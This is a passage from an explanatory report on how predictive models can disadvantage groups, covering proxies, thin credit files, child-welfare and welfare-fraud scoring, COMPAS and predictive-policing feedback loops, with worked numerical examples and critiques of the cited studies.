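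Until September 2017, the student loan company Earnest used the "Cohort Default Rate", a federal figure for the average default rate associated with each college, in its model for refinancing student loans, according to its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The office alleged that this made the model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. The office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reported that Earnest would pay $2.5 million and stop using the rate. Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

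The allegations include no approval rates by race, so the size of the effect isn't public. They also don't establish whether a college's default rate predicted repayment within each racial group. It might have, if degrees from some colleges led to poorly paid work for students of every race. The office alleged that Earnest's staff chose features and weights they hypothesized would predict default, and never tested the models for disparate impact. Applicants would have had trouble discovering the problem, because the menu of reasons employees could select for a refusal did not always include the educational features.

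England used schools' past results to grade pupils in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. Wonkhe's *A level inequality is baked in, not a 2020 phenomenon* explains that the "calculated" grades combined these grades and rankings with each school's results in previous years. In a simplified version, if 10% of a school's chemistry pupils usually get an A and it has 20 this year, the top two get an A and the third gets a B, even if she is better than anyone the school has taught before.

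The evidence on whether this method hurt poorer pupils most is mixed. Schools Week reports that, in the results-day figures, the share of grades at C or above had fallen more for poorer pupils than for others. *Annex Q* (2020), a more detailed analysis by the exam regulator Ofqual, found that the overall reduction from teachers' grades was similar across social groups. Better-off pupils lost more at A and A*, while poorer pupils lost more at lower grades. Pupils eventually received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

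Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) compared the grades with those of 2018 and 2019. This comparison can detect a new disadvantage, but it uses the existing gap between richer and poorer pupils as its baseline. It also can't detect the harm to the third chemistry pupil. If the method marks down some strong pupils and marks up some weak ones in every social group, the averages can match those of earlier years while many individual grades are wrong.

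Ofqual's measure of class was itself a proxy. It grouped pupils by an index of child poverty in the area where they lived, so a poor child in a prosperous area would count as well off.

### Letting a model use the attribute

Some researchers argue that developers should often keep race or gender in a model, because deleting it can harm the group the deletion is meant to protect. Suppose 10% of employees without a career gap leave a firm within a year. Among those with a gap, 10% of the women and 30% of the men leave, perhaps because the women were mostly raising children and more of the men had lost earlier jobs. If 80% of people with gaps are women, a model without access to gender will estimate the risk for everyone with a gap as 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. A model that uses gender will estimate the women's risk as 10%, the same as for employees without a gap.

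Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found the same kind of error in their diabetes data. A model without race estimated the risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient of a certain weight and height at 1.15%, below the 1.5% threshold for screening. The true rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. Without race in the model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening that was likely to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have had an unnecessary one.

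People who lack information may also use race as a proxy for it. The lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* cite research by Agan and Starr (2018) on rules that stop employers from asking about felony convictions on application forms. Applicants with convictions got more callbacks, but Black applicants could lose out overall, apparently because employers used race to guess who had a record.

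The benefit of using race in a model varies between applications. It was large in the diabetes data, but in Fuster and colleagues' mortgage data, adding race to the random forest barely improved its ranking of borrowers. The reliability of the label also matters, because a model that predicts rearrest can learn differences in policing more precisely when it uses race.

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to using race or gender in a model is the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. In mortgage lending this has been illegal since the Fair Housing Act of 1968, even if the lender's aim is more accurate predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues say the law is less clear when race is used to correct an error in another feature, as in the example of a college correcting for teachers' biased letters. They argue that if regulators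 closely examined the choices people make in building a model, such as its label and training sample, the law could safely allow more use of race and gender. In its 2026 opinion on disparate impact, however, the Justice Department objects to rules that push employers towards decisions based on race.

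## People recorded too little and people recorded too much

Lenders have little data on people who have rarely borrowed, while public agencies keep extensive records on people who depend on their services. Poor people are more likely than others to fall into both groups, so the amount of data that institutions hold can put them at a disadvantage even when every entry is correct.

### How a thin file hurts a good borrower

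A thin file is a credit record with too little history to predict repayment well. Someone who has paid one credit card on time for a year may be a careful borrower, or may not have had a bad month yet. The lender's estimate of their risk therefore stays closer to the average applicant's than it would after twenty years of on-time payments.

Suppose a lender rates creditworthiness in points. Applicants' true ratings average 600, with a standard deviation of 100. Each file gives a reading of the true rating that includes some random error, or noise. If ratings and noise both follow bell curves, the lender's best estimate is

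estimate = average + w × (reading − average), with w = V/(V + N)

where V is the variance of the true ratings (100² = 10,000) and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise in a thick file has a standard deviation of 50, w is 10,000/12,500 = 0.8. If the noise in a thin file has a standard deviation of 110, w is only 0.45.

Suppose two borrowers both have a true rating of 720, and their files both happen to give a reading of 720. The lender estimates 696 for the borrower with the thick file and 654 for the one with the thin file. If it approves applicants above 680, only the borrower with the thick file gets a loan.

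The same thing can happen to whole groups. If two groups are equally creditworthy, but everyone in group A has a thick file and everyone in group B has a thin one, the lender will approve about 19% of group A and 12% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.63. The estimates would still pass a calibration test, because people with an estimate of 680 have an average true rating of 680 in both groups.

Noise can also raise a group's approval rate. If the approval line were 560, below the average, the lender would approve 67% of group A and 72% of group B, because noise would lift some risky borrowers over the line. Thin files lower a group's approval rate mainly when lenders refuse most of its applicants.

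### Noise in US credit scores

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this effect in US mortgage lending. They linked 50 million people's credit reports from 2009 to 2017 to property records and marketing data. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

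They then measured how often VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked an applicant who kept up with their debts above one who defaulted. It did so for 86.3% of pairs of non-minority applicants and 80.5% of pairs of minority applicants. The figures were 86.8% for higher-income applicants and 78.7% for low-income applicants.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better algorithm could narrow the accuracy gap. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Training separate models for each group made little difference to the gap, as did giving the smaller group more weight in training, whether they used logistic regression or more flexible methods. The same facts predicted default in much the same way in every group, which left little for a better algorithm to improve.

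The files themselves mattered more. The score ranked 72% of pairs correctly among people with one or two accounts, and 85% among people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Differences in the length of files, past defaults and types of loan explained about half of the accuracy gap, both for minority and for low-income applicants. Most of the rest of the gap was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict, but their evidence is only suggestive.

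To see how much noise affects approvals, they estimated a model of how lenders combine a credit score with other information. The standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, the same ratio as in the example above. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. If scores were equally precise for both groups, minority applicants' approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from lenders no longer refusing creditworthy people by mistake.

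Lenders also approved about 35% of low-income applicants, but more precise scores would raise that by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because lenders would also identify risky borrowers they now approve by mistake. Noise therefore seems to explain much more of the racial gap in approvals than of the class gap. The estimate for low-income applicants is the less certain of the two, and both assume that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and adjust for it.

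### Too few records of a group

Underrepresentation means that a group's share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the model will be used to assess. This is a different problem from a thin file. Suppose seasonal workers make up 5% of a lender's past borrowers but 20% of its new applicants. A month without pay is normal for a seasonal worker but a warning sign for an office worker. A model fitted mostly to office workers may mark down seasonal workers even when their files are long and complete, because the training data has too few examples to show that such gaps are normal for them.

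More records of other seasonal workers could correct this if the files identify them as seasonal, but would not help an applicant whose own file is nearly empty. Blattner and Nelson's experiment with extra weight suggests that underrepresentation was not the main problem in US credit scores. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, underrepresentation did little harm on its own.

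The best-known case comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two standard collections of faces for testing such software were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so a program could fail on a third of darker-skinned women and still get a good overall result. These percentages are direct evidence that the tests were unrepresentative, but weaker evidence about the training data, which the companies had not published.

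Face recognition is a related task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It has improved greatly since 2018. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) find an error rate of about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. Errors are much more common with surveillance images. The software still makes more errors on women than on men and on Black people than on white people, and many systems also do worse on East Asian people. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after a false match, mostly of Black people.

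NIST's *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes two kinds of error in facial recognition. Software can match photographs of two different people, which may happen more often for a group with too few faces in the training data. It can also fail to match two photographs of the same person, often because one of them is poor, such as an underexposed picture of someone with dark skin. This second error is closer to the thin-file problem in lending, because extra training faces can't restore detail that the camera missed. That may be one reason the Federation of American Scientists expects more balanced training data to reduce the gaps between groups but not close them.

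### Families the county knows well

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a model to help screen reports of child neglect. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as a support for staff, who decide whether to investigate. The tool searches records from the county's jail, courts, mental health services and other agencies, and gives a score from 1 to 20. The model does not use race as a feature. It was trained to predict whether a court will remove the child from home within two years, a proxy for harm that depends partly on the county's own decisions.

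The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* that the tool "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". A wealthier parent can hire a nanny or see a private doctor about an addiction without entering the county's database, while a poorer parent who turns to public services leaves a record.

This can happen even when the records are accurate. Suppose a county has 1,000 low-income and 1,000 better-off families, and 100 families in each group have a parent who has been treated for addiction. Serious harm later comes to children in 20% of the families with a treated parent and 5% of the rest, so the true rate is 6.5% in both income groups. All 100 low-income parents used a public clinic, but 90 of the better-off parents paid for private treatment, which the county has no record of. A model trained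 on the county's records will estimate a 20% risk for families with a recorded treatment and 5.7% for everyone else. If the county investigates families above 10%, it will investigate 100 low-income families and 10 better-off ones, and miss 90 better-off families with the same risk.

Missing records protect these 90 families but hurt a borrower with a thin credit file. A credit file includes payments made on time, so a longer history can help a reliable borrower. The county mostly records families' troubles, so a family looks safest when the county has no records on it.

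*The Devil is in the Details*, an ACLU audit, examined a version of the tool using data on reports from 2010 to 2014. In 97% of Black households and 80% of other households, someone had at some time been eligible for public benefits, and the tool could count that eligibility no matter how long ago it was. Under the county's rules, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of others high-risk, partly because the county judges a whole household by its highest-scoring child.

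The audit also found that much of this information added little to the model's accuracy. Juvenile probation records affected 27% of Black households and 9% of others. When the auditors retrained the model without them, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Removing the mental health records and all the permanent markers as well lowered that share by less than one percentage point. These figures measure how well the model predicts removal, so they can't show how much the records reveal about actual harm.

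### What happened when staff used the tool

Used alone, the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children, according to a study reported by Medical Xpress (2022). But the county never intended it to be used that way, and the evidence on how staff used it is more favourable.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) analyzes 79,725 reports of child neglect made between 2010 and 2019. Before staff had an algorithm to score reports, they investigated those about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those about white children. The algorithm reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, it roughly halved the gap, from 6.4 points to 3.3. The effect was largest for high scores, where staff must investigate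 unless a supervisor agrees not to.

The gap in removals within three months also fell, by 1.7 points, or 48%, though this result is only marginally significant. To estimate it, the researchers used a comparison group of abuse reports, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the tool predicts. The overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, though the improvement seemed to last for high-risk reports. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, but an evaluation by outside researchers, summarized in Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), also found that racial gaps had narrowed.

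These studies compare Black children with white children, but Eubanks's main complaint is about the difference between poor and better-off families. A county could narrow the racial gap by investigating more poor white families. Allegheny County's earlier *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributed a smaller racial gap in open cases to an increase in cases involving white children. That is consistent with this possibility, though the evaluation did not measure income.

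*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) did look at class. It covered more than a million investigations in 121 US counties that had adopted risk models for a later stage, when caseworkers decide whether maltreatment took place. After the counties adopted the models, caseworkers confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children but more often for poor children. The effects varied between counties, and Eiermann did not assess whether the additional findings were correct. Still, this is good evidence that a model can reduce a racial disparity while increasing a class disparity.

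Higher scores for poor families may be accurate. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty itself contributes to maltreatment. If so, part of the difference in scores would come from historical bias rather than from which families have records kept on them. Separating the two would require records of the families who paid privately, which the county's database lacks.

### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

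Welfare offices also hold unusually detailed records on poor people, since applicants must hand over information that other residents can keep private. Rotterdam used such records to score welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) describes how journalists at Lighthouse Reports exposed the model's racial and gender bias, which fell most heavily on migrant mothers in deprived areas. Rotterdam has since abandoned the model. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

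Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the city's code and results. The model used 15 features, none of which directly stated gender or ethnicity. The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an investigation can distress someone who has done nothing wrong.

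In a test that had no consequences for applicants, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as Westerners. The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, but widened a gap between full-time parents and others.

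The city tried the adjusted model on real applications in the summer of 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than the old process but wasn't much better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved the model that November.

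Over half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. This mismatch probably made the model predict too many problems, which would explain part of the failure. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations. Nobody has clearly explained why the bias changed direction.

The city's tests compared applicants by nationality, gender, age and parenthood. They couldn't have detected bias against poor people in general, because everyone the model scored was applying for welfare. A council of welfare recipients that the city consulted had sharply criticized the whole project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

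### Whether more data would help

Many tenants pay rent on time for years without improving their credit scores, because the payments never reach their files. In the earlier example, suppose a rent history reduces the noise in a thin file from 110 points to 60. The lender's estimate for the good borrower rises from 654 to 688, which is enough for a loan. But at the less selective lender, whose cutoff is 560, the estimate for an applicant with a true rating of 540 drops from 573 to 556, and the applicant loses the loan. More data helps applicants who are better than their files suggest and hurts those who are worse. Rent data can help very few applicants if landlords report only missed payments.

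The evidence on adding data is limited. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans (small, expensive loans that usually don't appear in ordinary credit files), the accuracy gap did not shrink. They mention bank-account transactions as a more promising source but did not test them. They also found that wrongful refusals would become more unequal between groups if lenders relied on credit scores alone, so the other information lenders already collect seems to help minority and low-income applicants.

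Bank records also show far more than whether someone pays the rent, including visits to a clinic or money sent to relatives. Asking for consent offers limited protection, because if most applicants with healthy accounts agree to share them, a lender may reasonably treat a refusal as a bad sign, which penalizes people who value their privacy.

Being recorded by public services may do more harm. Eubanks warns that parents who fear a high score may avoid the services they need, and that the resulting stress could lead to abuse or neglect.

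## Amplification during training and feedback after deployment

Amplification occurs when training turns a small difference between groups in the records into a larger one in a model's output. It can happen the first time anyone trains a model, as when a model trained on loan officers' decisions refuses women more often than the officers did. A feedback loop takes longer, because a model's decisions must first change the data used to train the next one. For example, if police find drugs mostly where a model sends them and the next model is trained on those finds, a feedback loop forms even if both models fit their data perfectly.

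### How a threshold enlarges a gap

Suppose an employer records only which side of a city its trainees live on and whether they finish their course. 55% of trainees in the north finish, compared with 45% in the south. 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B live in the south, so 53% of group A and 47% of group B finish. A model trained on these records will give everyone in the north a score of 0.55 and everyone in the south 0.45. The groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.47, match the records. But if the employer accepts only people who score above 0.50, it will take everyone from the north and nobody from the south. It will therefore accept 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points, compared with six in the records.

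The threshold caused this, since the scores were accurate. A developer trying to maximize correct predictions would choose the same threshold, because it predicts the more common outcome in each district and is right 55% of the time. Accepting 55% of northerners and 45% of southerners by lottery would keep the gap at six points but would be right only 50.5% of the time. A threshold of 0.40 would remove the gap, because the employer would accept everyone.

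Amplification can occur without biased labels, and it can also make a past bias worse. Cowgill's imaginary recruiter chose the candidate from the elite college 80% of the time, and a model trained on those choices did so every time.

### Racial gaps in COMPAS scores

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that common models worsen racial bias as well as repeating it. They analysed 60,789 COMPAS scores from the file that ProPublica published, and used three methods to compare Black defendants with similar defendants of other races:

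- Weighting counts some people more heavily than others until the two groups have, for example, the same mix of ages.
- Matching pairs similar people from the two groups and discards those without a match.
- A causal forest uses many decision trees to sort people into sets with similar characteristics, then compares the groups within each set.

Black defendants' risk scores were an estimated 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. For Hispanic defendants, four of the five estimates were between 5% and 10%, and the other was 20%.

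The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the file. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the file, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai express these figures as ratios of 0.4821 and 0.3755, where 1 would mean equal treatment. The shortfall from 1 grew from 0.5179 to 0.6245, an increase of 20.58%. They say the model accounts for 20.58% of the final disparity, but the increase of 0.1066 is only 17% of the final shortfall of 0.6245. They also suggest judging the ratios by the four-fifths rule, but it does not apply because it compares rates of favourable outcomes, and these are rates of high risk.

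An earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou found the same pattern in US mortgage applications from 2019. A model trained on lenders' approvals and refusals increased the racial disparity by over 13%.

### What the COMPAS file can reveal

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call ProPublica's file the COMPAS training dataset, but its label is the score that COMPAS had already given each defendant, so Northpointe must have built COMPAS before those labels existed. The logistic regression therefore imitates COMPAS, and it exaggerates the racial gap in COMPAS's output. The file can't show whether COMPAS exaggerated a gap in its own training data. The mortgage study is a better test of amplification because it compares a model's decisions with the decisions the researchers trained it on.

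The "causal effect of race" is also hard to interpret. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, so changing only the recorded race, as Collier did at St George's, would leave a defendant's score unchanged. Any effect must come through other facts, such as a person's arrests or employment. If the effect of race includes all of discrimination's influence on those facts, comparing only people with the same custody status will leave out part of it.

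The estimates may also include differences that have little to do with how COMPAS treats race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they held criminal history equal, but their list of variables doesn't include previous arrests or convictions. If Black defendants in the data had longer records, they would have higher scores even if COMPAS gave the same score to everyone with the same record. Using the same methods, the study also found that married defendants' scores were 31% to 33% lower than those of similar unmarried people, and differences in criminal history could explain much of that gap too.

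Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute the amplification to bias in arrests. But they trained the model on COMPAS scores rather than arrests, and a threshold can amplify a gap even when every label is correct. They note that their estimates resemble an 11% racial gap that other researchers found in pretrial detention, and treat this as a strong sign that biased arrests influenced the scores. The similarity is weak evidence of a common cause because detention and risk scores differ.

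### Whether fairness constraints cost accuracy

Critics say that forcing a model to treat groups more equally makes it less accurate, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these critics measure how accurately the model predicts rearrest, not crime. If police arrest Black people more readily than other people for the same conduct, a model that is worse at predicting rearrest may be better at predicting crime.

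This reasoning is sound when the groups offend at the same rate and the police catch more offenders from one of them. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little. It could also push scores the wrong way for robbery and assault, where Fogliato and colleagues found that police arrested a smaller share of Black offenders than of white ones.

Their own results are mixed. One constraint required the model to rate equal shares of Black and other defendants low-risk. When they checked it against two years of follow-up data, the adjusted model rated 98% of Black defendants and 99% of others low-risk, achieving equality by flagging almost nobody. It rated 250 of the 262 Black defendants with a recorded reoffence low-risk, up from 107 before the adjustment. Among the 179 other reoffenders, the number rose from 124 to 171, and bias in arrests against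 Black people can't explain the extra errors in this group.

Another constraint, meant to equalize error rates, reduced accuracy much less. The share of correct predictions fell from 74.6% to 74.2% for Black defendants and from 78.5% to 77.5% for others. The adjusted model wrongly rated 27 Black defendants high-risk, down from 96, but it also rated 133 Black reoffenders low-risk, up from 62. This is better evidence that a constraint need not reduce accuracy much, although a court would still have to decide which errors matter more.

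In the mortgage study, a constraint raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494 and cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. The model's accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15 points, but accuracy meant agreement with lenders' past decisions, so the fall doesn't measure how many of the extra borrowers would have defaulted.

### A feedback loop between two areas

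Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained how this can go wrong with a model based on an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B, with equal crime. Red balls represent recorded crimes in A, and black balls represent those in B. Every day has three steps:

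1. The officer draws a ball at random and puts it back. Red means patrolling A, and black means patrolling B.
2. The officer may find a crime there, with the same probability in both areas.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer happens to visit A and find a crime. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of visiting A the next day is two in three. Any crime in B that day goes unrecorded because the officer was not there to find it.

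As balls accumulate, each new one changes the share of red balls less, so the share settles, but it can settle at any value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. In general, the long-run share follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for proportions, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Suppose police have patrolled A more in the past, and the urn starts with three red balls and one black. A will then receive 75% of patrols on average, and more than half of them in 87.5% of cases. However long the process runs, the records won't show that crime is equal.

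In this example, the original imbalance persists but doesn't grow on average. It does grow if crime rates differ even slightly. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the number of black balls compounds slightly faster than the number of red ones, so the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If their reports reflect true crime rates and carry the same weight as officers' discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, which is close to correct. But they also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that assumes one crime temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. Its predictions seemed prone to runaway feedback even when many of the records came from residents.

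Their remedy is to leave some discovered crimes out of the data. If officers visit A 90% of the time, the police should record only 10% of the crimes they discover there and 90% of those they discover in B. New records then accumulate at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the crime rate in A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the crime rate in B, so they reflect crime rates rather than patrols. This worked in the simulations, but it assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas.

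### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated such a loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on 2010 police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on public health data. The records were concentrated in West Oakland and near International Boulevard, which had 200 times more drug arrests than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

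The algorithm would have sent police mainly to low-income and minority neighbourhoods, although the estimates suggested that drug use was much more widespread. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find additional crime where they patrolled, the algorithm chose those places more and more often. This would happen even if the original records were representative, as HRDAG, the human rights group where both researchers worked on the study, points out in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016).

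The simulation doesn't describe a system that anyone used. Oakland's police rejected predictive policing, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) notes that PredPol has said it uses neither drug offences nor arrests to make predictions. The choice of crimes matters because the loop depends on what officers discover for themselves. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Few drug users report themselves, so drug records depend much more on where officers look.

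### Evidence from real patrols

The best-known field test took place in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Officers received daily maps marking 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the areas on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the other days. The officers didn't know which method had produced each map. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

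*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the areas to patrol and days when analysts did. Among Black, Latino and white people arrested, 86.6% were Black or Latino on the algorithm's days and 86.2% on the analysts' days. Arrests inside the chosen areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had about twice as much crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two police divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third.

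This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm didn't immediately change whom police arrested. It tells us little about feedback, because the two kinds of map alternated from day to day for eight months at most, and a bias building up in the police records could have affected both. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest, and they could not tell whether arrests were already biased under both methods. Akpinar and colleagues note that researchers affiliated with PredPol carried out the study.

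Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the places PredPol selected in a US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019 PredPol added burglary to the crimes it used there. It still calculated the old list of target areas but stopped sending it to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the instruction to patrol. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 target areas, but they widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, the disparity widened because arrests of white people fell. There was weaker evidence that patrols increased recorded traffic incidents and arrests of Black people in those incidents.

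These results suggest that the direction of feedback depends on the crime. If patrols prevent burglaries, the next round of data will contain fewer of them, and the algorithm will send officers elsewhere. If patrols produce more traffic records, an algorithm that used those records would send officers back to the same areas, though PredPol didn't use them in this jurisdiction. Jabri observed real decisions changing real records, but did not follow the algorithm through later rounds to see whether the disparities grew.

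The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that PredPol's real predictions for Haverhill, Massachusetts, were concentrated in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could more crime, or more reporting of crime, in those neighbourhoods.

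### When victims don't report crimes

Removing arrests from the data doesn't remove all the bias, because victims in some places are less likely to call the police. If one district has 100 robberies and victims report 20% of them, police will record 20. If another has 60 and victims report half, police will record 30. A model trained on these records will send more officers to the second district, although the first has more robberies.

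Akpinar and colleagues simulated this using survey data on victims in Bogotá, Colombia. Although their models learned only from victims' reports, they predicted too few hot spots in districts where people reported less and too many in some others. Patrols in the simulation had no effect on later records, so there was no feedback loop, but real patrols might have an effect. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that people report more when they regard the police as legitimate, so heavy-handed patrols could reduce reports from a neighbourhood.

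Unequal reporting doesn't always hide crime in Black neighbourhoods. In one US study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Neighbourhood poverty wasn't consistently related to reporting.

Feedback loops can also differ in which neighbourhoods they send more police to. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols under eight sets of assumptions. It compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. Both produced feedback loops, and in some cases the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods. PredPol gave Black and white neighbourhoods the most similar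 shares of police in five of the eight cases, but its bias grew faster, and the researchers warn that it might become worse over a longer period. The results depend on assumptions about detection, such as a 50% chance that a single officer in a neighbourhood notices a given crime.

### Loans and jobs that leave no record

Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring and lending, like policing, produce selective labels, though the mechanism is slightly different. A patrol adds records that can justify more patrols, whereas a lender that refuses an applicant cannot discover that the refusal was wrong.

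Suppose 90% of seasonal workers would repay a loan, but a lender has lent to only ten of them and, by bad luck, three defaulted. It estimates a repayment rate of 70%. If it lends only to groups with an estimated rate of at least 80%, it will refuse all seasonal workers from then on, and the estimate will stay at 70%. If all ten had repaid, the lender would have overestimated the rate, but it would have continued lending and later defaults would have corrected the mistake. Overestimates of a group's risk can therefore last much longer than underestimates.

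This is more likely to hurt small groups. With ten past borrowers, the lender has a 7% chance of seeing a repayment rate below 80%. With 100, the chance is under 0.1%. Refusal can also keep an individual's credit file thin, which makes the next lender more likely to refuse. Occasionally accepting people whose prospects are uncertain, as in the hiring rule that Li and colleagues tested, would break the loop, though it would also lead to some bad loans or hires.

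When the label is a past decision, the data include refusals, so bias amplified by one model can enter the training data for the next. The employer that accepted only northerners might later train a new model to predict acceptance. The new labels would show an acceptance rate of 100% in the north and 0% in the south, but not that some of the rejected southerners could have finished the course.

There is less evidence for feedback loops in lending and hiring than in policing. Ensign and colleagues ran their experiments only on policing. The reasoning suggests that such loops can occur in lending and hiring too, but it doesn't show how often they do or how large they become.

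## Bias that language models bring from general text

An employer with no hiring records can use a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, to rank applicants. Developers trained the model on a vast amount of text in which people often describe one another unequally, so its answers can differ by race or gender even without data on the firm's past decisions.

### From text to a decision

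Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in web pages, books and other writing, a stage called pretraining. The label is the word that came next. Most developers then train the model further on human preferences, adjusting it to produce more of the kind of answers that people rate highly. An employer who uses the finished model supplies a prompt, which might contain an instruction, a job advert and a résumé. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its answer comes from those probabilities.

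Suppose an employer asks a language model to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to interview an applicant, and the software always takes the more likely word. If "yes" has a probability of 51% for Emily's résumé and 49% for an otherwise identical one from Lakisha, only Emily gets an interview. If the probabilities are 81% and 79%, both do. A slight association between a name and a good applicant therefore changes the decision only in borderline cases.

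### Associations between words

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured such associations in word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it. They used GloVe, a widely available set of embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text.

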